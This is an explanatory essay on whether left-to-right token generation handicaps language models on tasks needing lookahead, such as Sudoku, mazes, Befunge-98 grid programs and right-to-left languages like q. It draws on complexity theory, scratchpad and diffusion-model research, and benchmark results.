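# Does writing left to right limit language models on tasks that need non-linear, two-dimensional planning?

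## What does it mean for a language model to write from left to right?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, nearly all of which write from left to right. They add one small piece of text at a time to the end of what is already there and never go back to change an earlier piece. Some researchers argue that this is a handicap when the beginning of an output depends on its end, as in a route through a maze, a Sudoku grid or a program whose characters sit on a two-dimensional page. Others reply that the order in which a model produces symbols is a poor guide to what the network has computed beforehand. The two sides disagree partly about the evidence, but much of the disagreement comes from people using "left to right" and "limit" to mean several different things.

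### Tokens, prediction and sampling

Language models write text in pieces called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of spaces, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Most developers build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. The resulting tokens don't correspond especially well to either letters or ideas. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, blame them for the trouble models have had counting the r's in "strawberry".

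The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a small example of next-word prediction. Given the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words, the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The network computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

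The program still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which makes the text dull and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "your" comes up about 15% of the time. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax, and lower values make the most probable token more likely to be drawn. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. The program then appends the chosen token and runs the network again on the longer text. If it chose "all", the most probable next token is "the", at 0.77.

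Models that write from left to right are autoregressive, meaning they produce tokens in a fixed order and condition each one on those before it. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) notes that the user's prompt is simply the first part of this sequence, so it has no special status once generation has started.

### The probability of a whole sequence

These one-step probabilities also fix the probability of any longer text. For three tokens,

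p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂),

where the bar means "given". For a longer text the product has one term per token, and the term at position t is p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Take the textbook phrase again, treat the prompt as given, and suppose that after "all the" the model gives "fish" a probability of 0.50. The continuation "all the fish" then has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.50, or about 0.17.

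This factorisation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for every distribution over sequences and for any order of the tokens. We could start with the probability that the third token is "fish", multiply by the probability that "the" comes just before it, then by the probability that "all" comes first given the other two, and again get 0.17. A sequence of D tokens has D! such orders (six for three tokens), as Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Factorization Curse*.

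However, the orders agree only if every factor is correct, and a network trained in one order has learned only one set of factors. Kitouni and colleagues trained models on invented pairs of keys and values, then asked for one member of a pair given the other. The left-to-right model returned the correct value for a key 100% of the time, but the correct key for a value 0% of the time. A model they trained to fill in blanks, with the share of blanks varying at random, scored 100% in both directions. Orders that are mathematically equivalent can therefore give very different results in a trained network, though this experiment tested recall rather than planning.

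### Output order, internal computation and training

Addition is perhaps the simplest case of an output whose beginning depends on its end. In 29 + 57 = 86, the 8 comes first, but it is 8 rather than 7 because adding 9 and 7 produces a carry. Getting the 8 right takes lookahead, which means working out a later part of an output before writing an earlier part that depends on it. Whether a model manages this depends on its output order, the computation inside the network and its training, and people often conflate the three when they argue about left-to-right writing.

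Output order is the order in which the tokens of the final answer appear, here 8 and then 6. An autoregressive model commits to each token it emits. The token becomes part of the context for everything after it and "is never revisited", as *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) puts it. Methods such as speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens and then checks them in parallel, speed up generation, but the model still cannot settle a token until it has settled the one before. This commitment does little harm in ordinary prose, where the next sentence can correct the last, but a wrong symbol in a sum or a program stays in the answer. Masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, are the main alternative to a fixed order.

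Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process all the positions in the existing text in parallel. The network therefore doesn't have to compute the 8 before the 6, even though it writes the 8 first. It could in principle add the units in an early layer, add the carry in a later one, and have both digits ready before writing either. Wyatt and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-J-6B, an older open model, in which researchers could read the next two or three tokens from the activity of its middle layers.

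However, the model does the same amount of this computation for every token, easy or hard. It produces each token with one run through its layers, called a forward pass. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a 4×4 Sudoku. The row, the column and the numbers already in place allow either a 1 or a 3 in the first blank. A later blank can only be a 3, so the first must be a 1. A model filling the grid in reading order therefore has to make its hardest decision first, with no more computation than it has for the trivial ones that follow.

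Developers train the network on existing text by adjusting its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. In the example above, it is 0.82 for "all", 0.26 for "the" and 0.69 for "fish", and it would be zero if the network gave the correct token a probability of 1. During training, the network receives the correct preceding tokens even where it would have predicted wrong ones, a practice called teacher forcing. A network learning to predict the 6 in 86 always receives the correct 8, but when generating text it receives whatever digit it produced itself.

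Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that critics confuse teacher forcing with autoregressive generation, although the two can fail in different ways. A developer can also change one and keep the other. In multi-token prediction, for instance, the network predicts several future tokens from a single internal state. The next-token loss is also only part of training. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages. The first two, pretraining on very large collections of text and tuning on examples of instructions and responses, use that loss. The last trains the model to give whole responses that people prefer.

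Noci and colleagues at Apple tested three versions of a language model on Sudoku, all of which wrote their answers from left to right. The standard next-token model solved 78% of 4×4 puzzles and 12.5% of full 9×9 ones. The second version had dummy "pause" tokens before the answer, which only give the network extra computation, and it solved 86% and 12.5%. The third fed the network's internal states back into it for several steps before certain tokens, and those states were trained to predict the next several tokens of the solution. It solved 93.5% and 35.5%. Output order therefore cannot explain the differences between the versions. The third version changed both the computation and the training, so it is harder to say how much each contributed to its gain over the second.

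### Working before answering

Every model described so far begins its answer at once. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) let models write intermediate text first, which they called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, the model starts with the ones digits, adding 9 and 7 to get 6 with 1 to carry. It then adds 2, 5 and the carried 1 to get 8, and only after that writes the answer, 86. The model still writes one token at a time and never erases any, but it can now work out the digits in a different order from the one in which they appear in the answer. It can also take as many steps as the problem needs and look back at the results it has already written.

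Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100,000 examples of adding numbers of up to eight digits. Without a scratchpad, even the largest model tested failed to learn the task, though at one billion parameters it was tiny by present standards. With a scratchpad, models above a certain size learned it and could partly extend the skill to numbers of nine and ten digits. A scratchpad also raised a larger model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%.

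Most authors now use "chain of thought" to mean much the same as "scratchpad". *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves "scratchpad" for a workspace that stores results for later steps to reuse, but this distinction matters little for writing order. A reasoning model is a model trained to write a long scratchpad before it answers. An argument about models that must start with the first symbol of the answer may therefore not apply to reasoning models.

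### What "limit" can mean

The claim that writing left to right limits a model may mean that no setting of the model's parameters gives the right output, that ordinary training will not find such a setting, or only that the model succeeds less often or needs more computation than it would with a freer order. People who accept one of these claims often reject another, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

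In principle, a left-to-right model can match any distribution over strings exactly, including one over correct Sudoku solutions, because the chain rule breaks the distribution down into next-token probabilities. But the network also has to compute each of those probabilities in a reasonable time. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some distributions, a single next-token probability is far harder to compute than the score of the whole string. For example, suppose each string is a logical formula followed by true-or-false values that satisfy it. Checking a finished string is quick. But to give the first value its correct probability, the model has to determine whether any solution begins with that value, which amounts to solving the formula. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no family of networks whose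 size grows only polynomially with the length of the string can do this for every formula.

The result concerns worst cases as length grows, for models that write the string directly. A scratchpad lets a model compute much more. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, prove that one artificial neuron, applied repeatedly to a suitably encoded input and its own earlier outputs, can simulate any computation that finishes in polynomial time. Hard formulas stay hard, but a scratchpad mostly removes the worry that the answer is out of reach in principle for tasks that a conventional program solves quickly.

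Training may not find good parameters even when they exist. For example, Magen and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can learn the single neuron from complete worked scratchpads, whereas learning it from final answers alone is computationally hard if one-way functions exist (a basic assumption of cryptography). Much of the other evidence on learning comes from small networks trained from scratch on artificial tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan used the path-star task, in which a model must give the route from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a named endpoint. They reported that teacher forcing failed completely, even though the task has a simple solution.

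Theory also offers some support for the opposite view. According to *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025), if a test of limited size can tell a model's output from its training text by looking at several tokens at a time, then the model's next-token loss can still be lowered. A model with a low enough loss would therefore pass all such tests. The two findings are compatible because the theorem doesn't establish that training on a given task will get the loss that low.

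Claims about reliability and efficiency are more modest and much easier to support. The best-known claim is that errors compound. If every token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Bachmann and Nagarajan set out this argument but think it misses the deeper problem. They argue that a model that is right 99% of the time at each step may well have learned the task, and an outer program that checks its output and backtracks could recover a correct answer.

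Writing left to right can also increase the amount of training data a model needs. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, revisited the path-star task, which other groups had by then shown left-to-right models could solve. They found that these models do learn the task, but the number of training examples they need climbs steeply as the graph grows, while for diffusion models it rises far more slowly. The apparent inability to learn the task in 2024 now looks, at least on graphs of moderate size, like a need for many more training examples.

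Public benchmark scores are mainly evidence about reliability and efficiency. *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes autoregressive generation as still the dominant approach and notes that it achieves state-of-the-art results despite committing to tokens in sequence. Those results are evidence against a severe limitation on commonly tested tasks. They are weaker evidence about mazes and grids, where a low score could equally come from writing order, scarce training data, or tokens that fit the layout badly.

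## Why might writing order matter for code laid out on a grid?

In Python, programmers can usually add a forgotten step by inserting a line, without disturbing the rest of the file. A few languages instead lay programs out on a two-dimensional grid, where an instruction depends on what is above and below it as well as beside it. These programs often run in a very different order from the one a language model writes them in, so they are a natural place to look for harm from writing left to right.

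### The argument

The case for a handicap has three premises:

1. Some tokens near the start of the output depend on decisions about later parts. This is a fact about the task, and anyone can check it by examining correct outputs.
2. The model has not made those decisions when it writes the early tokens. The relevant evidence is theory about what a network can compute before it writes, experiments on whether next-token training teaches lookahead, and studies that search the internal activity of trained models for plans.
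3. The model cannot go back and change the early tokens. This is true of a single pass by an autoregressive model. Work on scratchpads, drafts and coding agents bears on how much the constraint matters in practice, and masked diffusion models show what changes when the order is free.

If these premises all hold, the model has to guess the early tokens, and a wrong guess stays in the output. Tests on grid programs, mazes and puzzles check only this conclusion, not each premise separately.

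The argument also assumes that later tokens can't make up for a poor early guess. This holds for Sudoku, because each puzzle has one solution. But a program has many correct versions, so a model that writes an odd first row may still be able to build a working program around it.

### How Befunge-98 runs a program

The best-known grid language is Befunge. According to Wayne's *A Brief Introduction to Esoteric Languages*, Chris Pressey created it in 1993 and aimed to make it as hard to compile as possible. Pressey's *Funge-98 Final Specification* (1998) defines the rules of the later version, Befunge-98. Every instruction is a single character in its own cell. An instruction pointer starts at the top left and moves right, executing whatever it lands on. The characters `>`, `<`, `^` and `v` send it right, left, up and down. The pointer skips spaces, and if it runs off the edge of the code, it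 re-enters at the opposite end of the same row or column.

The program keeps its numbers on a stack, where the last number added is the first removed. A digit adds its value to the stack. The colon copies the top number, the minus sign replaces the top two numbers with their difference, and the full stop removes the top number and prints it, followed by a space. The underscore removes the top number and sends the pointer right if that number is zero and left otherwise. The `@` sign ends the program.

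These rules are enough to write a countdown from five:

```
5>:.1-:v
 ^     _@
```

The table follows the pointer through its first trip round the loop. A character's place in the text is its position in writing order, counting the line break as the ninth character.

| Step | Instruction | Place in the text | Effect | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `5` | 1 | adds 5 | 5 |
| 2 | `>` | 2 | turns the pointer right | 5 |
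| 3 | `:` | 3 | copies the top number | 5 5 |
| 4 | `.` | 4 | prints 5 | 5 |
| 5 | `1` | 5 | adds 1 | 5 1 |
| 6 | `-` | 6 | subtracts 1 from 5 | 4 |
| 7 | `:` | 7 | copies the top number | 4 4 |
| 8 | `v` | 8 | turns the pointer down | 4 4 |
| 9 | `_` | 17 | removes a 4 and turns the pointer left | 4 |
| 10 | `^` | 11 | turns the pointer up | 4 |
| 11 | `>` | 2 | turns the pointer right | 4 |

The pointer then repeats the loop with 4 on the stack, then with 3, 2 and 1. On the fifth trip the subtraction leaves 0, so the underscore sends the pointer right, onto the `@`. The program has printed 5 4 3 2 1. It contains eleven instructions, and the pointer has executed 46, counting repeats.

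### Which characters depend on which

The order of writing matches the order of execution in row one but not in row two, where the pointer enters at the underscore, the seventeenth character, and travels left to the `^`, the eleventh. A model writing this row from left to right must therefore write the `^` that ends the return path before the underscore that sends the pointer along it.

Three characters in row one make sense only once row two is known. The pointer is already moving right when it first reaches the `>`, so the instruction changes nothing until the pointer comes back up from the `^` and has to turn right. The second colon makes a spare copy of the counter because the underscore, ten characters later, will remove one. The `v` sends the pointer down, so it is useful only if the right code is beneath it. To write the `>` as its second character, a model must either guess well or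 have already decided that the program will loop and where the loop will re-enter. Deciding this in advance is a small example of the lookahead that the argument requires.

The number of spaces in row two depends on row one. If the `>` is in column i and the `v` in column j, counting from one, row two needs i − 1 spaces, a `^`, another j − i − 1 spaces, and then `_@`. Here i is 2 and j is 8, which gives one space and then five. This suits left-to-right writing, since row one is already complete when the model reaches row two. The model only has to count columns correctly. Writing four spaces instead of five would be a counting error, which a freer writing order wouldn't necessarily prevent.

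The alignment also makes the finished program brittle. Here is the same program with a space after the full stop in row one:

```
5>:. 1-:v
 ^     _@
```

A space does nothing when the pointer crosses it, but this one pushes the `v` into column 9, directly above the `@`, so the program prints 5 and stops. A more useful edit would be to add `a,` after the full stop. This should print each number on its own line, since `a` puts 10 on the stack and the comma prints the corresponding character, a line break. But it moves the `v` to column 10, where row two has no character. The pointer runs off the bottom, comes back in at the top of the same column, meets the `v` again and loops forever. Adding two more spaces in row two, between the `^` and the underscore, would fix this.

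A person with a text editor can make that repair quickly, but a model writing in a single pass can't change row one once it has started row two. If row one then turns out to need another instruction, the model could still put it in one of the five empty cells on the return path, but the instruction would run at a different point in the loop.

Larger programs need more planning. If the pointer has to climb from row ten back to row one, every row in between must keep that column clear or hold something harmless there, and the model writes those rows before the one that sends the pointer up. A model could make this much easier by reserving one column, such as column 40, for every return path and padding each row to fit, since Befunge-98 doesn't limit a program's width and the pointer skips spaces. It would then need one decision at the start instead of a detailed plan of the whole grid. A coding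 agent can also avoid the problem by writing a Python program that places each character by its coordinates.

The failures of real models are hard to trace to writing order. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) mentions a wrong pointer direction at a branch as a typical error in Befunge-98. A model could make that mistake because it wrote the branch before planning the path, or because it misremembered which way the underscore sends the pointer when the value is non-zero. The second explanation is plausible because GitHub has only 86 public code repositories under the language's name, compared with 684,596 for Python.

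### From a grid to a string

A language model receives and writes a grid as a string, usually row by row, with a line break after each row. This conversion is called serialisation. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) uses the same arrangement for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to their neighbours, and puts a separator token at the end of every row. If each row has W characters and one line break, the character in column x of row y is number

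(y − 1)(W + 1) + x

in the string. Horizontal neighbours remain next to each other, but vertical neighbours are now W + 1 characters apart. On the 80-column page of the original Befunge, the character directly below another comes 81 places later.

Real source files are less regular because most writers leave out trailing spaces. The distance from a cell to the one below it is then the length of the upper row plus one. This distance is nine in the countdown, both from the `>` to the `^` and from the `v` to the `_`, but it changes from row to row in a longer program.

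Tokens complicate the count further. A tokenizer may store the five spaces of row two as one token, or combine a colon and a full stop into another. The model then has to account for the number of characters in each token to determine which characters sit directly below others. Wyatt and colleagues blame the same sort of difficulty for miscounting the r's in "strawberry".

Position encodings, the part of a transformer that represents where each token stands, seem to work poorly when distances vary. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce strings such as long runs of 0s and 1s. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on a substantial share, and their accuracy on longer strings often fell well below 50%. The models did worse on more repetitive strings. Wen and colleagues think the models find a stretch of text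 resembling what they have just written and copy whatever follows it, which fails when many stretches look alike. Models would have the same problem with a Befunge grid full of blank cells.

Their remedy was to give each token a row number and a column number instead of a single position. The model can then copy a string onto the next line by looking up the same column in the row above. One-layer models with this encoding perfectly copied strings up to 1,000 times as long as those they were trained on. These models still write from left to right, so the improvement comes from how they represent the layout. The column numbers count tokens rather than characters, though, so a tokenizer that merges spaces would still misalign a Befunge program.

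In *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, Lo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how serialisation affects accuracy. They trained one model to receive grids as text and a closely related one to receive them as images. The simplest task was to transpose a matrix, turning its rows into columns. With text input, accuracy fell from 92.7% on 12×12 matrices to 0.8% on 20×20 ones, while with images it was still 90.8% at the largest size. In Conway's Game of Life, where each cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours, accuracy with text fell from 86.5% on 4×4 grids to 46.6% on 8×8. With images it stayed above 99.7%.

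The image model had an extra visual component, which could explain some of the gap. To test this, Lo and colleagues drew the serialised text of the matrices as a picture, which kept the image input but removed the two-dimensional layout. This version did worse than plain text, which suggests that the layout was helping. The advantage was less consistent in a third task, factoring a matrix into two triangular ones. Models trained on 3×3 matrices did almost equally well on that size with text (99.8%) and images (98.3%), but on 4×4 matrices they scored 15.3% with text and 88.4% with images.

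These results weaken the argument that writing order causes models to write bad grid programs. A model can also fail because it loses track of columns when reading its input, before it has to plan anything. A masked diffusion model can fill in the cells in any order, but it still works on the same string, so vertical neighbours are as far apart for it as for a left-to-right model.

### Imports, signatures and declarations

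Ordinary code also has this problem, because it often introduces things before the code that uses them. A Python file conventionally begins with imports, the lines that load outside libraries, although only the code further down shows which libraries are needed. A function begins with its signature, which fixes its name and inputs before the body that uses them. Many languages also require a program to declare a variable before using it. Human programmers often write in a different order. They may start with the value a function should return, work backwards, and add the import last.

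Suppose a model begins a Python function with `def total(prices):`, but halfway through, the body turns out to need a tax rate as well. The model can't go back and add a second input to the signature, but it can write the rate into the body as a fixed number, or finish the function and then write a better one. A forgotten import is even easier to fix, because Python accepts imports in the middle of a file. The model can also import a library in case it is needed and never use it. A bad guess in Python therefore usually leads to clumsy code, whereas in Befunge it may produce a program that never stops.

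The model also has less to guess in ordinary code. A request to plot a list of prices already implies a plotting library and an input containing the prices. The early tokens depend on later ones, but both follow from the request, and a model that has seen many similar files can predict the import without planning the body in any detail. Good performance on ordinary code is therefore only weak evidence that models plan ahead.

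### Languages that evaluate from right to left

The dispute became more concrete in July 2025, when the programmer Gabi Teodoru published an essay about q, a terse language that banks and trading firms use with the database kdb+. Most languages multiply before they add, but q has no operator precedence, according to the documentation from KX, the company behind it. Each operator takes everything to its right as its right-hand input. In Python, `2*3+4` is 10. In q it is 14, because q adds 3 and 4 first and then doubles the result.

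Teodoru argued that this is awkward for a model that writes from left to right. Suppose it has written `2*3` and then needs to add 4. In Python it can append `+4`. In q, `2*3+4` means `2*(3+4)`, so the model should have started with `4+2*3` or put an opening bracket before the 2. Teodoru reported that Claude had learned the rule but had trouble writing code that followed it, and proposed having models write a Python-like language, Qython, which a conventional program would translate into q. The essay distinguished this from writing Hebrew or Arabic, where models produce the text from the first letter to the last and the display software handles the direction.

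Python has the same difficulty in places. A model that has written `3+4` and then needs to double the result can't just append `*2`. In nested function calls such as `sum(sorted(prices))`, the outer function comes first in the text and runs last, and models write such expressions all the time. Mathematicians also say "the square root of the sum", naming the final operation first. Writing q from left to right means working from the outermost operation inwards, which is a reasonable way to plan an expression if the model knows at the start what the outermost operation is.

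Critics of the essay offered a simpler explanation, that models make mistakes in q because their training included little of it. Most q code is the private property of financial firms. Hogan, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, provide the best support for this explanation. Their group, mainly at Morgan Stanley, further trained open Qwen-2.5 models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, first on q code, then on solved problems, and finally by reinforcement learning. The best one solved 59% of the test problems at the first attempt and beat Claude Opus 4, the strongest general model tested. Even the smallest beat GPT-4.1. All of the trained models still wrote from left to right, so more training on q was enough for a large gain.

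But Hogan and colleagues built their benchmark by translating Python solutions to programming puzzles, and they acknowledge that the resulting q is "quite Pythonic". It uses loops and short statements, with one step per line, where an experienced q programmer might write a single dense expression. Right-to-left evaluation matters most in such expressions. The experiment shows that scarce data was a large part of the problem, but it is weaker evidence on whether direction adds to the difficulty of q as specialists write it.

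The other reply was that a model can think in one order and write in another. A reasoning model can work out `2*3` in its scratchpad, notice that it has to add 4, and only then write `4+2*3` as its answer. The early tokens still depend on later decisions, but the model has already made those decisions when it starts the answer. This doesn't help a model that answers immediately, and it uses extra tokens.

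Scores in q have since risen sharply. In 2025 the best model solved 74% of the problems in KX's own benchmark, given ten attempts at each. A year later, Rich reported 97.6% for Claude Opus 5 working as a coding agent in *How Coding Agents and Frontier Models Reshaped What’s Possible in q*. KX changed both the grader and the set-up between the two results, so they aren't strictly comparable. Rich also reports that putting frontier models into coding agents raised scores from roughly 50% to more than 80%. An agent can run its code, see that `2*3+4` gives 14, and rewrite the line. We would therefore expect this gain if models had been hurt by being unable to revise what they had already written, but also if they didn't know q very well, since running code helps correct those mistakes too.

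Rich, who works at KX, blames a combination of right-to-left evaluation, scarce public code, q's terse syntax and its use of the same symbol for many meanings. These scores can't separate the causes. A cleaner test would be to train the same model on equal amounts of code in two versions of a small invented language that differ only in the direction of evaluation. Any difference in scores would then be due to direction.

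## Can a left-to-right model produce such outputs in principle?

The chain rule guarantees that correct next-token probabilities exist for the countdown program, as for any other output. But the network still has to compute them, and sometimes computing them for the first token takes as much work as finding the whole answer.

### The first cell of a Sudoku

Let Z(s) be the total probability of all complete outputs that begin with the text s. The correct probability that token a comes next is then

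p(a | s) = Z(sa) / Z(s).

When we multiply these fractions from the first token to the last, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving only the probability of the whole output. This also works in any other order, provided Z covers all the outputs that match the tokens already placed, wherever they are. So any order can produce any distribution. The difficulty is computing Z, which is a sum over every possible way of finishing the output.

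A 4×4 Sudoku is small enough to do the sum by hand. Every row, column and 2×2 box must contain the digits 1 to 4, and the dots are blanks:

```
. . 3 4
3 4 1 2
. . . .
. . . .
```

Suppose the model has to write a completed grid, with every valid completion equally likely. The top-left corner can be 1 or 2, and nothing in its own row, column or box favours either, but four completions have a 1 there and only two have a 2. The correct probabilities are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, and they depend on the two bottom rows, which the model hasn't written yet. Adding one clue, a 2 in the second cell of row three, leaves only one completion, and the corner must then be 2.

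As in Noci and colleagues' puzzle, the first cell is easy to fill once a later one is known. The second cell of row one has to be 1, which leaves 2 for the first. A large network can probably work out both easily before writing the first digit, but a hard 9×9 puzzle can require a long chain of deductions to settle the first cell.

Some puzzles would stay hard in whatever order a model filled in the cells. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *On Powerful Ways to Generate* that Sudoku is NP-complete when generalised to grids of any size. This puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves every case of such a problem. If every puzzle had an order in which each step was easy to find and carry out, following that order would be an efficient method for Sudoku. The NP-completeness result describes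 how the work grows with the size of the grid, so it doesn't imply that ordinary 9×9 puzzles are hard, and a short conventional program can solve those by trial and error.

### When the next token is too hard to compute

Lin and colleagues proved their hardness result for strings made of a logical formula followed by true-or-false values that satisfy it. The result holds even if the network can take any polynomial amount of time per token and its number of parameters can grow polynomially with the length of the string. It also holds if the parameters come from unlimited data and computation, or from an oracle. Better training therefore can't overcome this limit, because the required parameters don't exist.

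The proof uses a next-token probability to decide whether any given formula F has a solution. One simple construction adds a new first variable, A, and forms the formula "not A, or F". This always has a solution with A false, but it has one with A true only if F has a solution. If F has m variables and s solutions, the correct probability that A is true is s/(s + 2ᵐ), so we only need to check whether the model's probability is above zero. The theorem assumes that no family of polynomial-size circuits solves every NP-complete problem, which is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

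Lin and colleagues also show that, under the same assumption, no such model can approximate all these probabilities even to within a constant factor. Real language models give every string at least a tiny probability because of the softmax, and a model that does this must rank some invalid string at least as high as a valid one.

A related problem arises when the output has to meet a condition, such as passing a set of tests. If we filter an efficient left-to-right model's outputs with a quick check, there may be no efficient left-to-right model that writes exactly the outputs that pass. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that such cases exist if P ≠ NP. We could still generate outputs from the original model and discard the failures, but we might wait a very long time for a success.

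Lin and colleagues also found that hidden text makes left-to-right models more powerful. If a model writes hidden text before the visible string, it can produce exactly the members of any set in NP, the class of problems with quickly checkable solutions. For example, it can privately write some true-or-false values and then write a formula that they satisfy, so every formula it outputs has a solution even though the model never had to solve one. Hidden text after the visible string adds no power. Hidden text before it makes the string's probability hard to compute, since many different hidden texts could have led to the same string.

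This trick works only if the model can choose the problem as well as the answer. If a user supplies the formula or the Sudoku clues, the model can't start from a solution and work backwards. But a request for a Befunge program leaves the layout open, so the model can privately decide where the return path will run and then write a first row that fits it.

Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, reach a similar conclusion while requiring only that models draw tokens with roughly the right frequencies, not that they calculate each token's probability. One example is a number followed by its prime factors, such as 8633, 89, 97. A conventional program can easily generate such lists by picking two primes and multiplying them. A left-to-right model that remembers nothing except the visible text has to write the product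 and then factor it, which is believed to be infeasible for large enough primes. A model that can insert tokens anywhere can write the factors first and then put the product in front of them.

Writing from right to left would work just as well in this example, but Arnon and colleagues also prove that no fixed order is enough for the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. They built one such generator whose output an inserting model can produce exactly. But under a stronger cryptographic assumption, there are other distributions that a conventional program can sample efficiently and an inserting model can't.

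Private memory can also get around this limit. Arnon and colleagues show that a larger network can replace k bits of this memory, but it may have to be about 2ᵏ times as large. A few bits therefore help little, but enough memory to hold both primes solves the factoring example completely. A scratchpad can serve as this memory if it doesn't count as part of the output.

### How much can a transformer compute before it writes?

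The results so far apply to any efficient network. In a transformer, the fixed number of layers also limits how many steps the model can perform one after another before producing a token, however long the input is.

Theorists describe this limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve if their gates can take majority votes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarises earlier results that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. These results assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the field in much the same way.

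Many familiar problems probably lie outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. One is deciding whether one point can be reached from another in a directed graph, which is like a maze with one-way passages. Another is simulating a finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and changes its state after each. Following the pointer through a Befunge program is similar. The countdown from five takes 46 steps, and changing the `5` to a `9` raises this to 82, but the network still has the same number of layers. A model may recognise a countdown and predict its output without tracing it, but an unfamiliar program may not offer such a shortcut.

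A scratchpad relaxes the limit because each token goes back into the network as input, so each pass can continue where the last one stopped. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, one step per token, using attention to look up what the machine has stored. How much computational power the transformer gains depends on how the scratchpad's length grows with the input length, n.

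| Length of scratchpad | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most problems that need logarithmic memory, which probably excludes one-way mazes |
| Proportional to n | Any finite-state machine, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| Proportional to n² | Also one-way mazes |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that a conventional program can solve in polynomial time |

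A short scratchpad therefore adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no specific problem for which a scratchpad of logarithmic length helps, and under somewhat different assumptions about numerical precision, a model with one stays inside TC⁰. Longer scratchpads help a great deal but may take a lot of computation. A 100×100 maze has 10,000 cells, so a scratchpad of n² tokens would be 100 million tokens long. The general construction allows for that many, but a method designed for grid mazes could need far fewer.

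The upper limits in the table hold for ordinary transformers, but the proofs of what a scratchpad makes possible assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation of the network's internal values. They also show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them. Even so, they show that a fixed number of layers need not prevent a left-to-right model with a scratchpad from handling long routes or programs. With a scratchpad of polynomial length, the model can solve only problems in P, so it cannot solve generalised Sudoku unless P = NP.

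Writing out the answer also provides some of this extra computation. By the time a model reaches the last cell of a Sudoku, it has made one pass for each earlier cell and can use the results. It has no earlier passes to use for the first cell, although that cell may require the most lookahead.

### What do other orders and editing add?

Masked diffusion models can fill in blanks in any order, and they can fill in several at once. Yang and colleagues examined which of these abilities matters. Filling in several blanks at once saves time. They prove that a masked diffusion model with a long enough context can match the fastest parallel algorithms in the number of rounds it needs. For example, it can determine whether a graph is connected in about log n rounds, while a left-to-right model needs a number of steps proportional to n. *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers*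 (2025) proves a similar advantage for generating random samples, provided the diffusion model has a scratchpad.

To isolate the effect of order, Yang and colleagues then restricted the diffusion model to one token per round and gave the left-to-right model the same blanks to compute with. Matching the blanks matters because they can be useful even before the model fills them in. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes them as a workspace where the network can store and refine intermediate results. Under these equal conditions, freedom of order did not let the diffusion model solve any problem that the left-to-right model couldn't.

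In the proof, the left-to-right model writes each token along with its position. In the second row of the countdown program, it could write "position 17, underscore" and then "position 11, caret". Attention lets it look up what it has already put in each position, and a simple program can assemble the grid afterwards.

This seems to contradict the factoring example, in which insertion did help. Arnon and colleagues explain that they require the model to write the finished string directly, so a list of positions and tokens doesn't count. Both results are correct in their own settings. Order matters much less when the model can write in its own notation first and have the text assembled later than when it has to produce the final text directly.

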